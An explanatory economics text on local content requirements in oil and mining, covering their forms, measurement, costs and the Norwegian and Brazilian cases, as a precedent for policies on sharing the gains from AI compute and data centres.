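# Local content requirements in oil and mining as a precedent for sharing the gains from AI

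## What local content requirements are and how they work

A local content requirement is a rule or contract term that obliges a company to use a set amount of a country's labour, goods, services, capital or technology. Governments write these requirements into mining codes, petroleum laws, licences and individual contracts, most often where a foreign company extracts and exports a valuable resource. Australia brought them into trade policy in 1948, when it restricted the imported parts that British car makers could use in their Australian plants and offered cheap finance to those that put more Australian work into their cars. Britain and Norway adopted policies with the same aim for their oil in the 1970s. *A Local Content Decision Tree for Emerging Producers* (Marcel, Tissot and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that, by the middle of the 2010s, 82 to 90 per cent of the world's petroleum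 reserves lay in countries with legal provisions on local content.

Governments have since begun to ask similar things of companies that build data centres, store data or offer artificial intelligence (AI) services. Several decades of such bargains in oil and mining, many of them disappointing, help in judging which conditions might spread the gains from AI beyond the companies that earn them.

The term "local content requirement" originally meant a rule that a certain fraction of the inputs in any product sold domestically must come from domestic producers. Ing and Grossman, in *Local Content Requirements*, a 2024 collection of studies by economists, apply it more broadly to any law or regulation that requires or encourages local inputs or services, including tax breaks and cheap loans for companies that comply. Tordo, Warner and colleagues, in *Local Content in the Oil and Gas Sector* (2013),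 define local content by its result, as the benefit beyond its own output that an extractive industry brings to the rest of the economy through its links with other sectors.

### Five forms

An employment requirement reserves jobs for local workers. Ghana's 2012 mining regulations reserve all administrative and labouring posts, and officials decide case by case how many foreigners a company may put in technical and management posts.

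A purchasing requirement covers goods and services. South Africa's 2018 Mining Charter gave mining companies five years to ensure that 70 per cent of the goods they use are made in South African factories.

Ownership requirements govern who holds a company's shares. Indonesia, for example, has a divestment requirement, which requires foreign mining companies to sell part of their shares to Indonesian buyers.

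Technology transfer means the company must teach or do its research in the country. Under rules from the 1980s and 1990s, oil companies in Norway had to agree to carry out at least half of their petroleum research and development there, according to *Local content, supply chains, and shared infrastructure* (Östensson, 2017), a survey for the United Nations University's development economics institute, UNU-WIDER.

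Output reservation sets aside part of what the project produces for domestic users. When De Beers needed a new licence to mine diamonds in Botswana in 2005, the government obtained a guarantee that a percentage of the country's diamonds would go to cutting and polishing firms located there.

Companies subject to a purchasing target usually have to follow set procedures for plans, tenders and reports. A mining company in Ghana files a five-year procurement plan, reports on its progress every year and faces sanctions if it falls short. It also has to buy certain items locally, from a list published by the state's Minerals Commission that grew from eight products in 2014 to 28 by the early 2020s. Many states also set how much extra companies should pay for local goods and services. Oil operators in Ghana must, as far as possible, choose Ghanaian suppliers even at prices up to 10 per cent higher,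 and Kazakhstan used a margin of 20 per cent. The extra amount paid over the cheapest equivalent elsewhere is called the cost premium. A company that breaks the rules in Nigeria risks a fine of 5 per cent of the project's value or cancellation of the project, while in Kazakhstan it could lose its licence.

Some states don't make local content compulsory. Chile sets no targets and instead pays for training and supplier programmes, often jointly with the mining companies. Other states ask companies only for "best efforts". Jane Korinek and Paulo De Sa, in their chapter on mining in Ing and Grossman's volume, judge that such requests achieve little by themselves. World trade rules forbid many compulsory requirements, though few governments have brought a case over mining or oil.

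### Measuring what is local

The basic measure is a fraction:

local content (%) = local value ÷ total value × 100

The numerator of the local content ratio is open to dispute because a supplier can be local in several senses. It may be registered in the country, be owned by citizens, or make goods there. Suppose a mine spends $100 million a year on goods from three suppliers. The columns on the right show how many millions count as local under each definition.

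| Supplier | Mine pays | Registered | Owned by citizens | Produced in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a foreign machine maker; imports half the value in parts and assembles locally | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Trading company with local owners; imports for 46 and resells for 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Manufacturer abroad | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local content | | 80% | 50% | 19% |

The mine is the same in every column. The last column uses the definition of local value added in Esteves, Coyne and Moreno (2013), *Local Content Initiatives*, which is the value of a firm's output minus everything it buys from abroad. On that measure, the foreign-owned branch adds nearly four times as much value to the country as the trader with local owners, which is why Esteves and colleagues argue that neither ownership nor place of registration is the critical factor.

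Real measures of local content differ as widely as those in the invented example. According to figures that Östensson reports, local content in Nigeria's oil industry is 70 to 85 per cent when measured by the value of contracts that go to Nigerian companies, but 12 to 18 per cent when measured by spending on Nigerian-made goods. Mining companies in Zambia said that 80 per cent of their spending on goods went to local suppliers. Korinek and De Sa write that of the 1.75 billion dollars involved, about 87 million, or 5 per cent, paid for goods made in Zambia. Östensson, who draws partly on the same industry study, puts the share below 1 per cent. In Ghana, local purchases of the listed products rose from 148 million dollars in 2014 to 394 million in 2018, but a mining company can comply by buying from a reseller, so the rise is weak evidence that Ghanaian factories sold more.

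Local content also differs between goods and services. Östensson estimates that the purchases of a typical mine in a developing country are 45 per cent imported goods, 5 per cent local goods, 10 per cent imported services and 40 per cent local services. Its local content is therefore 10 per cent for goods, 80 per cent for services and 45 per cent overall, and a minister could cite any of these figures. A target for services such as catering, transport and security may only require what the company would have done anyway.

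Governments often know that value added is the better test but settle for one that is easier to check, sometimes after companies lobby them. South African mining companies appear to have met many of the targets in the 2010 charter, which depended largely on who owned the supplier, but firms that met the ownership test sometimes sold imports that displaced South African products. The government therefore switched to a manufacturing test in 2018. Ownership tests also encourage fronting, in which a nominal local owner or supplier satisfies the rule while a foreign firm keeps the real business. South Africa eventually needed a code of practice to define fronting as fraud.

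### Why states want them

Mines and oil fields employ few people relative to the money that passes through them. Marcel and colleagues point out that construction takes thousands of workers for a short time, while production, which can last 15 to 30 years, usually takes hundreds, often with more advanced skills. Capital, such as machinery, accounts for at least 75 per cent of the cost of producing oil and gas, and for 25 to 50 per cent in large-scale mining. The OECD's *Local content policies in mineral-exporting countries* (2017) also notes that mining generally creates few direct jobs in the regions where it takes place.

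Östensson estimates where a project's spending goes:

| | Mining | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, suppliers and infrastructure | 50–65% | 40–50% |
| Government revenue | 15–20% | 30–40% |
| Investors' returns | 15–20% | 20–30% |
| Social investment | 1% | 1% |

These are one economist's estimates, and he remarks that others are rare. They also combine wages and purchases, which hides how small the payroll is. Korinek and De Sa cite separate figures for mining, where goods and services alone take more than 40 per cent of total spending, against 10 to 20 per cent for taxes and royalties. A finance ministry that concentrates on taxes is therefore dealing with a fifth of a mine's spending or less, while a much larger share goes to suppliers and much of that leaves the country. Mining equipment is made by a few companies in a handful of countries, so even large, advanced economies rarely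 supply more than 30 per cent of the value themselves.

Extraction also gives a state bargaining power, because a good deposit yields a resource rent, the profit left after all costs, including a normal return on capital. An owner who earns a rent can pay somewhat more than necessary for local steel or welders and still want to stay, whereas a factory owner on thin margins would move. How much a state can demand rises and falls with the price of the commodity. Marcel and colleagues observe that oil companies generally accepted stricter rules while prices were high and looked for ways to soften them once prices fell.

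Taxes go mostly to the national treasury, while jobs and contracts can go to people who live near the mine. The company needs these people's goodwill, and local politicians can point to the jobs and contracts as benefits. But local people often miss out because business is concentrated in the larger cities. Most of the Ghanaian firms that supply mines, for example, are around Accra and Tema.

### The case for and the case against

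The economic case for local content requirements is that they can overcome two obstacles a free market would leave in place. First, purchasing managers work to short deadlines and often send inquiries only to a handful of firms that have served them well before, so a capable local newcomer never gets to bid, even though buying nearby would cut transport costs and waiting times. Second, small suppliers hesitate to train welders and fitters whom richer employers will then hire away. A rule that guarantees orders can get a firm past both obstacles and give it practice. This is the infant-industry argument, which holds that a government should protect young producers while they learn and withdraw the protection once they can compete.

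Supporters also hope for spillovers, which are benefits such as skills or know-how that reach firms and workers outside the regulated project. Mining has an advantage because much of its equipment has other uses, whereas oil equipment is highly specialised and expensive to make. A mining supplier can begin as an agent for a foreign brand, move on to repairs, then to spare parts, and eventually become a manufacturer. Spillovers can also arise for reasons other than local content rules. Small mining companies in Zimbabwe learned to source their own parts and maintain their own machines because they had no money for anything else, and eventually sold the service to others.

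Marcel and colleagues argue that the protection makes sense only if it is temporary and the favoured firms become cheaper or better over time, earn positive returns and widen the tax base. Critics doubt that governments can hold to these conditions. A supplier with a guaranteed customer has little reason to improve, and an official who decides which suppliers count as local can take bribes. Contracts may go to relatives of the ruling family or to loyal businessmen who merely collect a margin. Östensson also doubts that the historical models apply today. Countries such as Sweden, Canada and the United States built industries around their mines when transport was expensive, tariffs were high and cheap local labour mattered more, whereas a new supplier now faces global competition from the start.

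The limited evidence leans towards the critics. Kazakhstan threatened to revoke the licences of companies that missed its targets, but the local share of goods was only 13 to 14 per cent between 2010 and 2012, about the same as in countries with similar incomes. Korinek and De Sa conclude that compulsory numerical targets have not yet produced significant amounts of local inputs in mining, and that the results have been better for local hiring and some training. In the same volume, Dorothee Flaig and Susan Stone simulate seven recent measures, including South Africa's purchasing rule for mines, and find small, mostly negative effects. However, their model assumes full employment, so every new job must come out of another industry, which is unrealistic for South Africa. The case-study evidence is also limited, and in 2013 Esteves and colleagues complained of a marked absence of analysis of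 which rules work where.

Much of the disagreement comes down to one quantity, the speed at which the cost premium shrinks.

### Who pays the cost premium

In a simplified example, a mine sells 1,000 million dollars of ore a year, and its only cost is 400 million for imported inputs. With a 50 per cent tax on its 600 million profit, the treasury and the company receive 300 million each. If a local content rule then makes the company buy the same inputs at home for 500 million, profit falls to 500 million and each side receives 250 million. The treasury therefore bears half of the 100 million in extra cost through lower tax revenue, and no line in the budget records it.

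The treasury's share follows the tax rate. At 70 per cent it would bear 70 million, so the better a state is at taxing its resource rent, the more of its own local content bill it pays. (A company that makes no taxable profit, as many do in their first years, cannot pass the cost on at once.)

Who receives the 100 million matters as much as who pays it. Suppose the home supplier is a trader who imports the inputs for 400 million and resells them for 500 million. The local content rule then works as a tax whose proceeds go to the trader. The country gets 350 million, of which 250 million is tax and 100 million goes to the trader. A tax rate of about 58 per cent, with no local content rule, would have raised the same 350 million, all of it for the budget.

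Suppose instead that the supplier really makes the inputs and needs 500 million of labour and materials. The premium then pays for doing the work less efficiently. Some of it comes back as wages and the tax on them, and the country gains if those workers would otherwise have been out of work. If they came from other employers, the gain is mostly a transfer.

The infant-industry argument is that the supplier's price will fall as it learns. If the price falls by 10 million dollars every year, the premium disappears after ten years, having cost 550 million in total, of which the treasury has paid 275 million. The supplier can then compete without help. If the price never falls and the mine runs for 20 years, the premium costs 2,000 million, half of it paid by the treasury, and the supplier closes when the mine does. Marcel and colleagues accept the extra cost where it expands the tax base.

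### Why a higher target can yield less

A company that faces a large enough premium may stop complying. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, analyzed this for car makers in North America, where a car crosses the borders between Canada, Mexico and the United States tariff-free only if a required share of its value comes from the region. They imagine an assembler in Canada that buys its engines in North America to satisfy the rule but its transmissions from Japan. A stricter rule would force it to find a North American transmission. If that costs more than the tariff, the assembler pays the tariff and no longer has a reason to buy its engines in North America either, so the stricter rule reduces local content.

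In the full model a firm buys a great many parts, some cheaper at home and some abroad. As the required share rises, the firm brings home the parts with the smallest price gap first and then the dearer ones, so each step costs more than the last. With the values that Head and colleagues use for illustration, a firm for which home and foreign parts cost the same on average has a parts bill of

r^1.25 + (1 − r)^1.25

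where r is the required home share and the average cost of a home part is 1. Left alone, the firm buys half its parts at home. A requirement of 70 per cent raises its bill by about 2.5 per cent, one of 80 per cent by 5.9 per cent, and one of 90 per cent by 10.9 per cent. If the penalty for ignoring the rule is 10 per cent of cost, the firm complies up to a requirement of roughly 88 per cent and then drops straight back to half.

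Firms with excellent foreign suppliers stop complying at much lower requirements, and firms with good home suppliers never stop. Across all firms, local content rises with the requirement, peaks and then declines. The name comes from the Laffer curve in taxation, where a high enough tax rate brings in less revenue than a lower one.

The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 raised the regional content requirement for cars from 62.5 to 75 per cent. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024), in the journal version of *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, find that this cuts North American employment by about half a per cent for both cars and trucks once manufacturers can also move their assembly plants. Their 2022 calculation had shown a gain of 1.2 per cent, so the direction of the effect depends on how the industry is modelled, but both effects are small. The size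 of the penalty for not complying matters a good deal. When assembly plants are fixed, the 25 per cent American tariff on trucks keeps more manufacturers in Canada and Mexico within the rule and raises employment there, while the low tariffs on cars make it cheap to opt out. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements*, find losses in overall welfare before the peak of the curve, so the peak is not a sensible target.

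The same reasoning applies to oil and mining wherever the penalty is a sum of money. Lili Yan Ing and Rui Zhang, in another chapter of Ing and Grossman's volume, model suppliers to Indonesia's oil and gas industry who weigh the cost of domestic inputs against the penalty for not using them. Nigeria's 5 per cent fine would be 50 million dollars on a billion-dollar project, so a company facing an extra 100 million in costs for local inputs would save money by paying the fine, unless it fears cancellation. An investor who has not yet built a mine can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is built, it cannot be moved as a car plant can, and bargaining power shifts towards the state, which is known as the obsolescing bargain.

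### Where conditions can attach to AI

Governments can set conditions on AI companies' compute, data centres or model deployment. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A government could treat compute as Botswana treated diamonds, reserving part of it for universities or firms at home, perhaps at a reduced price. A requirement to buy locally would cover much less, because few countries make such chips, just as few make mining trucks.

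Like a mine, a data centre occupies a particular piece of land and has connections for power and water. Hiring and purchasing requirements can apply to its construction and upkeep. The developer may also sign a community benefits agreement, a contract promising a locality money, jobs or services.

Model deployment means making a trained AI model available to users in a country. A company can do this from servers elsewhere, so the state has no site to license and must bargain with access to its customers. It can, for example, impose a data residency rule, which requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Ing and Grossman count restrictions on where data is stored as local content requirements. An AI company facing such a rule is in a similar position to the car maker with the Japanese transmission. It can leave its model unavailable in the country if complying would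 cost more than the market is worth.

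## Norway: technology transfer through oil licences

Norway is probably the country that other oil states study most when they write local content rules. Norwegian officials chose which companies could drill, and during the 1970s they let companies know that they would favour those that trained Norwegians, bought from Norwegian firms and, later, placed research in Norway. They never set a percentage target of the kind Brazil later used in its oil auctions. By the 1990s Norway had oil companies able to run some of the world's largest offshore fields, and suppliers that sold abroad. Scholars still disagree about how much of this the rules caused, because Norway was already an industrial country when it found oil.

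### Choosing companies instead of auctioning fields

Norway invited companies to apply for licences in marked areas of the seabed, called blocks, and negotiated terms with the applicants it preferred, whereas the United States auctioned its offshore acreage. In the first round, in 1965, nobody had yet found oil, so the government had little to bargain with. According to *A Short History of the Norwegian Oil Industry* (Ryggvik, 2015), its officials believed they were competing with other North Sea countries for investment. Parliament cut taxes for the oil companies, and Norwegian firms received modest minority shares in 29 blocks. On the British side of the sea, British companies had a part in 283 of 346 blocks.

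Late in 1969 the American company Phillips found oil at Ekofisk, a giant field in the south-west of the Norwegian sector. Oil prices then rose, and several producing countries shut out the big Western companies. Nordås, Vatne and Heum (2003), in *The upstream petroleum industry and local industrial development*, write that these events greatly increased Norway's negotiating power, which kept growing into the early 1980s.

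Licensing gave the state leverage over oil companies because they wanted more than one field. A company that ignored Norwegian suppliers risked hurting its chances of winning the next licence. It could only guess how much money that would lose it, whereas it could have weighed a fine of known size against the extra cost of using Norwegian suppliers. Ryggvik judges that the threat was very effective as long as companies expected large new finds.

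### The 1972 preference for Norwegian suppliers

The supplier rule was Article 54 of a royal decree of 8 December 1972. Under it, Norwegian goods and services "are to be used" wherever they are "competitive, in quality, service, delivery time and price". The two largest shipbuilding groups, Aker and Kværner, had pressed for the rule. Shipowners opposed it because they earned their living abroad and had just entered the market for drilling rigs, and the minister of industry had to exempt rigs and supply ships. Officials did not use the article for about two years. When a crisis hit the shipyards in 1974, the yards demanded protection, citing similar measures in Britain.

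According to Heum's *Local Content Development* (2008), an oil company showed the ministry its list of bidders before inviting bids. The ministry could add Norwegian firms to the list but could not remove foreign ones. The company also told the ministry which bidder it had chosen before signing the contract, and the ministry could overturn the choice. It did so only once, in 1982, though Heum suspects that officials often made their views known earlier and more quietly. According to *Norway*, a set of slides by Olsen, a former adviser to the state oil company, the procedure covered every tender above one million kroner, and companies also had to present their tendering plans twice a year.

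The bidders' list gave Norwegian newcomers a chance to bid. It was not supposed to raise costs, because Norwegian firms still had to be competitive. But Nordås and colleagues think companies in the late 1970s and early 1980s probably chose some local firms that were not the cheapest.

### Statoil as learner and buyer

Parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, on 14 June 1972. Statoil had no experience, so the government gave it large shares in promising blocks and made foreign companies teach it. According to *A economia política do conteúdo local no setor petrolífero* (Schutte, 2021), a study mainly of Brazil, the state's minimum share in new fields was 50 per cent from 1972 to 1992. Until 1987 the foreign partners also had to pay the state's share of exploration costs.

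Statfjord, a field about as large as Ekofisk, is the clearest example of the arrangement. Statoil took 50 per cent in 1973. Mobil took 15 per cent and became the operator, the company that runs a field on behalf of all its owners, while Esso, Shell, Conoco and a few smaller firms shared the rest. Under the agreement, Statoil would learn from Mobil and replace it as operator within ten years. Mobil later campaigned to keep the job, telling politicians that Statoil lacked the skill. In Ryggvik's account, Statoil needed its 50 per cent share to hold Mobil to the deal, and it took over the field's three platforms in the late 1980s. At Gullfaks, found in 1978, Statoil was operator from the start, with Exxon paid to teach it as technical assistant.

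Statoil also helped decide who got contracts, because it sat in the groups of owners that ran each field. Five years after the Ekofisk discovery, Norway still had no engineering firm big enough to design a large platform. Statoil's chief executive, Arve Johnsen, helped merge smaller firms into Norwegian Petroleum Consultants in 1977, and Aker and Kværner had to give it some of their engineers. A British engineering firm had struggled with the first Statfjord platform, and Mobil did not want another inexperienced firm, so the new company designed the second platform with the American firm Brown & Root and the third alone.

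Being Norwegian did not guarantee a firm the work. Aker expected to build the second platform, but the contract went to a Kværner yard in Stavanger, with Statoil's evident approval. A monopoly supplier could have raised its prices and taken part of the resource rent that the treasury would otherwise have collected as tax. Statoil also had its own reason to want rival suppliers, since it was a large customer.

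Close ties between buyer and suppliers carried risks. In 1990 a journalist discovered that a group of Statoil employees in key positions had become part-owners of a vessel that was due to work under a Statoil contract with the Norwegian diving company Seaway.

### Research in return for licences

Draugen Industriminne's *Development contracts* (2018) records that, for the fourth licensing round in 1978, the government told companies it would judge applications partly on their technological and industrial collaboration with Norwegian firms. Working agreements with each successful company now covered its dealings with Norwegian contractors. This round also introduced the requirement to do at least half of the research in Norway, which extended to training connected with developing a field. From 1979, Schutte writes, companies could earn points towards future licences by commissioning research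 from Norwegian institutions, and officials sometimes valued technology transfer above money.

These agreements brought universities and research institutes into the industry. Heum thinks this broader knowledge base probably helped Norwegian firms later, when they had to work in deeper water, develop smaller fields and cope with swings in the oil price. World Oil (2016), a trade magazine, likewise credits the knowledge policy with technological change that cut costs. According to the magazine, a parallel policy of pushing foreign companies into joint industrial ventures was unsuccessful.

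### Results and costs

Estimates of the Norwegian share rest on different measures, so they do not form a single series.

| Period | What the figure covers | Norwegian share | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | All offshore activity | 28% | Ryggvik |
| 1978 | Local content, measure not stated | 62% | Schutte |
| About 2003 | Value added | About 50% | Nordås and colleagues |
| About 2008 | Value added in developing new fields | 50–60% | Heum |
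| About 2008 | Maintenance and operations | About 80% | Heum |

If the first two figures are comparable, the share more than doubled in three years. The research agreements had barely begun, so they cannot explain the rise. Olsen names the use of concrete platforms as the most important step, and much of the early concrete work was unskilled, with labourers using wheelbarrows and packing cement between steel bars. The high share in 1978 is therefore weak evidence that Norwegians had mastered oil technology. The later figures are stronger evidence, because Norwegian firms still held about half the work after the preferences had ended, although Nordås and colleagues warn that many of these firms were competitive mainly because they were close by.

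Exports are a harder test of whether Norwegian suppliers could compete, since foreign buyers did not have to favour them. Heum reports that foreign sales rose from 29 per cent of the suppliers' total in 1995 to 46 per cent in 2005. The value of those foreign sales more than tripled, while Britain's share of them fell from nearly 60 per cent to about 20 per cent. Almost all the growth therefore came from more distant markets such as North America, South-East Asia and West Africa. In 2012 oil suppliers exported goods and services worth 160 billion kroner, about 17 per cent of all Norwegian exports and more than any industry except oil and gas. The suppliers still depended on the oil price, and Olsen counts more than 45,000 jobs lost after it fell in the 2010s.

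Norway's marginal tax rate on oil profits was 85 per cent in the early 1980s, so the state bore most of the extra cost of using Norwegian suppliers. Suppose a Norwegian supplier cost 100 million kroner more than the cheapest foreign bidder on a field half owned by Statoil. The foreign partners would pay 50 million of that and recover 42.5 million through lower tax, so they would lose 7.5 million. The state would bear the other 92.5 million, partly as lost tax and partly through Statoil, which it wholly owned. Heum notes that companies therefore had little reason to resist, especially as a dispute might have delayed income from a new field.

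Neither Heum nor Ryggvik puts a figure on the total premium. Thurber and Istad write in *Norway's Evolving Champion* that costs in Norway came to look high and that Statoil was responsible for some significant overruns. They link Statoil's willingness to experiment to the lack of consequences for failure in a state-backed company. The overrun that ended Johnsen's career in 1988 was on an extension of the Mongstad refinery, so it had more to do with Statoil's ambition to become a complete oil company than with the preference for local suppliers. Thurber and Istad also credit the same long-term, engineering-led outlook with producing technical breakthroughs and helping to create a high-value service industry.

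### How the preferences ended

The oil price collapsed in 1986, at one point falling below ten dollars a barrel, and pessimism about large new finds was spreading. Competition for licences therefore gave Norway less bargaining power. Parliament cut taxes on foreign companies, and in the April 1987 round foreign companies became operators on eight of the 22 blocks. Norwegian companies had also grown more confident by then, since they had begun to run giant fields.

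European trade rules finished the job. Norway stayed outside the European Union but wanted access to its single market, and from 1989 it negotiated what became the European Economic Area, whose members may not favour their own firms. When the agreement came into force in January 1994, Norway abolished the text that had come from Article 54 and ended the research agreements. It could no longer insist that foreign oil companies set up Norwegian subsidiaries, and workers from the member countries gained equal access to jobs on the platforms. (Olsen dates the end of the preferences to 1992.)

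Heum writes that Norwegian politicians had not planned to withdraw the protection. He describes the climate in the early 1980s as "tending towards self-confident arrogance" and says it could easily have developed badly. Outside events intervened after the firms had gained experience but before bad habits had set in. The suppliers also faced open competition in a growing market, as yearly investment in Norwegian oil and gas rose from 32 billion kroner in 1990 to 79 billion in 1998.

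Norwegian firms continued to receive some help in other forms. From 1993 the oil industry and the authorities worked out common technical standards, called NORSOK, to cut costs. Ryggvik regards them as a new kind of protection, because engineers trained on them had an advantage on any project that used them. When South Korean yards took over most platform building from about 2005, Norwegian firms often still supplied the advanced equipment on board.

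### How much of the success the rules can claim

Norwegian shipowners held about a tenth of the world's merchant fleet in the mid-1960s, and almost every coastal town had a shipyard. Norway also had trained geologists in its mining industry, metal and chemical plants that ran continuous processes much as an oil platform does, and contractors who had spent the 1960s building dams. Heum calls it "a huge exaggeration" to claim that Norway developed its offshore skills from scratch.

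The history of drilling rigs strongly supports his argument. Aker designed its own floating rig after building part of one for an American firm, and by February 1974 it had orders for 25. Officials were not yet using Article 54, and the government had exempted rigs from it anyway. Norwegian shipowners were used to ordering vessels on speculation, whereas owners in the Gulf of Mexico waited for a drilling contract before raising the money. The concrete builders did not need the rule either. In 1973 they won a contract for a platform on a British field before they had won one in Norway. They lost that export market as both countries turned protectionist, and from 1976 they worked only in Norway.

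Americans made all the drilling equipment on the early Norwegian rigs, and American contractors ran the drilling. Most contracts for developing the Ekofisk field went to foreign firms. Norwegian firms moved into platform engineering and running fields only after the state had reserved shares for them, arranged teachers and steered contracts to them. Ryggvik concludes that the three Norwegian oil companies could never have succeeded without preference in the licensing rounds. He also concludes that protection was essential to the suppliers' later move into advanced work, though he can't say which measures mattered most.

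The state's failures help to separate the effect of its licensing policy from that of firms' existing skills. In the 1970s the government also drew the oil companies into refining and petrochemicals. One of them, Saga, belonged largely to shipping interests with no experience of making plastics, and the attempt nearly bankrupted it. The government had the same licences to offer, but it got much less where a firm had no related skill to build on. Norway did not try to make its weak steel industry a supplier to the oil companies, which bought steel wherever quality and price suited them.

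A comparison between countries supports this. Nordås and colleagues studied Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria and Norway and found their policies "surprisingly similar", with a national oil company, local content rules and demands for training in each country. By one estimate, Nigeria's local content was only about 5 per cent in 2002, when the country had been a significant producer for some 40 years. But the six countries differed in how openly and competently they applied the rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of existing industry from that of good administration. Tordo and colleagues, quoted in Stabroek News' *World Bank*, found that such policies had "achieved modest results" in petroleum-rich countries generally.

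Norway had a good civil service before it had oil. Its officials had regulated other natural resources, and Thurber and Istad describe how they deliberately built up their own knowledge of petroleum so they would not have to rely on the companies. A system that lets officials choose winners without publishing a price needs officials who are hard to mislead or bribe.

The claim that protection mattered little also comes from people with some interest in it. Norway's aid agency and petroleum ministry paid for the 2003 comparison, and INTSOK, which helps Norwegian oil suppliers find markets abroad, organised it. Those suppliers would gain if other oil states kept their markets open. The authors took sole responsibility for their conclusions, and the early success with rigs does not depend on their judgement. Ryggvik, who gives protection more credit, documents that success in the most detail.

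## Brazil: percentage targets in oil auctions

Brazil gave its officials much less discretion than Norway did. It sold drilling rights at auction, and from the first sale in 1999 a company's promise to use Brazilian goods and services counted towards its score. Bidders knew in advance how many points a promise could earn, which left officials little room for favouritism when they awarded a block. But the scoring also rewarded companies for promising more than Brazilian suppliers could deliver, and in 2017 the government halved its local content targets.

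### How the auctions scored a promise

Petrobras, the state oil company, held a monopoly on Brazilian oil production from 1953 until 1997. The law that ended the monopoly created a regulator, the National Petroleum Agency (ANP), which auctions blocks in rounds. Each company or group of companies submits a sealed offer. In the early rounds, the offer contained a signing bonus, which the winner pays the government up front, and the percentage of local content the company promised for exploring the block and for developing any field it found. In 2003 ANP began to score a third item, the amount of seismic testing and drilling the company would do. *Local content in Brazilian oil and gas auctions* (Mittelstadt 2019), a master's thesis in economics at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, gives the points available for each item.

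| Rounds | Signing bonus | Exploration work | Local content | Minimum local content for developing a deep-water field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (1999–2002) | 85 | 0 | 15 | none |
| 5–6 (2003–2004) | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% |
| 7–13 (2005–2015) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 55% |

ANP divided each offer by the highest offer for the same item and multiplied the result by the points available. In the first four rounds, a company that promised no local content could therefore still beat a rival that promised the maximum if its signing bonus was about 22 per cent larger. In 2003 and 2004 ANP kept this method but first put the local content promise through a much steeper formula:

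exploration index = (promise ÷ minimum)² − 0.8

development index = (promise ÷ minimum)⁵ − 0.5

Suppose two companies bid for a deep-water block with a local content minimum of 30 per cent. One promises 90 per cent in both phases, which gives it indices of 8.2 and 242.5 and all 40 points for local content. The other promises 60 per cent, which gives it indices of 3.2 and 31.5 and about 9 points. The 31-point gap is larger than the 30 points available for the bonus, so if both offer the same exploration work, the first company wins however small its bonus is.

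Local content promises rose accordingly, from an average of 40 per cent for the development phase in the third round to 90 per cent in the sixth (de Almeida and Martinez-Prieto, *The impact and effectiveness of local content policy on oil exploration*, November 2014).

### Promising years ahead

A promise also cost a company nothing when it bid. The winner paid the bonus at once, whether or not the block held oil, but most of the spending on Brazilian inputs came only if the company found a field and built platforms and wells there. About 5 per cent of the deep-water blocks in Mittelstadt's data had led to a commercial field.

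If the company found oil, the promise applied to its purchases for up to ten years. De Almeida and Martinez-Prieto point out that a bidder could not know what the Brazilian market would be like when it came to buy, or what equipment it would need, since that depended on what the drilling revealed.

The government then made the promises harder to keep. Until 2005, a company could choose which inputs to buy in Brazil as long as it reached the total. After that, it had to reach a separate minimum in each of 16 categories of goods and services, according to Katovich's *Can Natural Resources Promote Industrialization?*, a plan for a study of the policy's effect on suppliers. (The 2014 article dates the detailed lists to 2009.) Brazil had many competing construction firms but few generator makers, many of them branches of multinationals. A minimum for generators gave those branches a reserved market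 and little reason to lower their prices.

From 2007 companies also had to hire specialised certifiers to prove how much of each purchase was Brazilian. The registry eventually held 127,435 certificates from 3,324 firms. Certification was stricter than counting contracts with Nigerian-registered companies, because each certificate recorded the percentage of local content in the goods themselves.

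Martinez-Prieto simulated how the commitments could affect a field of 500 million barrels. The company had promised 37 per cent local content for exploration and 55 per cent for development. In the bad scenario, it missed 30 per cent of its commitment, paid 30 per cent more for Brazilian goods than it had expected, and produced its first oil a year late. The chance that the project would lose money rose from 3 to 47 per cent. Martinez-Prieto chose those three setbacks, so the result shows how sensitive a project was to them, not how often they happened.

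### What the treasury lost

The average signing bonus for an offshore block fell from R$57 million in the first four rounds to R$10.6 million in 2003 and 2004, in 2017 prices. The average number of bids per block fell from 0.92 to 0.12, and the average local content promise rose from 31 to 71 per cent.

Other auction terms changed along with local content. ANP cut the average block, on land and at sea, from 2,564 square kilometres to 199 and raised the number on offer from about 39 to more than 900 a round. Smaller blocks are worth less, and few companies can study 900 of them. The offshore bonus per square kilometre fell in the fifth round but returned to near its earlier level in the sixth. The bonus had also lost most of its weight in the score, so companies had reason to spend on exploration work instead. In the seventh round, ANP again offered more than a thousand blocks, but with milder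 scoring, and sold 22 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent in 2003 and 2004. This is some evidence that the rules mattered, although rising oil prices also helped.

To separate these influences, Mittelstadt built a structural auction model, which describes how a profit-seeking company would bid and then finds the costs that best reproduce the bids companies really made. He first estimated what blocks were worth from the output of existing fields, using the rate at which fields typically decline to forecast the rest. In the model each company has an imprecise estimate of a block's value, decides whether to pay the cost of entering the auction, and bids below its estimate, since the winner is probably a company that overestimated. The cost of producing the oil depends on the promise:

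production cost = value of the oil × [*l* × *L* + (1 − *l*) × *F*]

Here *l* is the promised local share, *L* is the cost of Brazilian inputs for each real of oil, and *F* is the cost of foreign ones. Mittelstadt estimated *L* and *F*, then set *l* to zero and recalculated the bonuses.

| | Deep water | Shallow water | Onshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with foreign inputs, share of the oil's value | 49% | 81% | 75% |
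| Cost with Brazilian inputs, share of the oil's value | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| Lost bonuses, R$ billion | 17.3 | 67.1 | 0 |
| Standard error of the loss, R$ billion | 28.7 | 452.5 | 0.5 |

Brazilian inputs raised deep-water costs by 7 points, or 14 per cent, which is about R$8 billion on a field of 500 million barrels. The government therefore bore part of this extra cost before any oil flowed, through smaller bonuses, and would bear more later through lower tax, as in the earlier mine example. About three-quarters of the estimated deep-water loss comes from the rounds after 2004, when the weight of local content in scoring bids had fallen to 20 points but the minimum local content for development had risen to 55 per cent.

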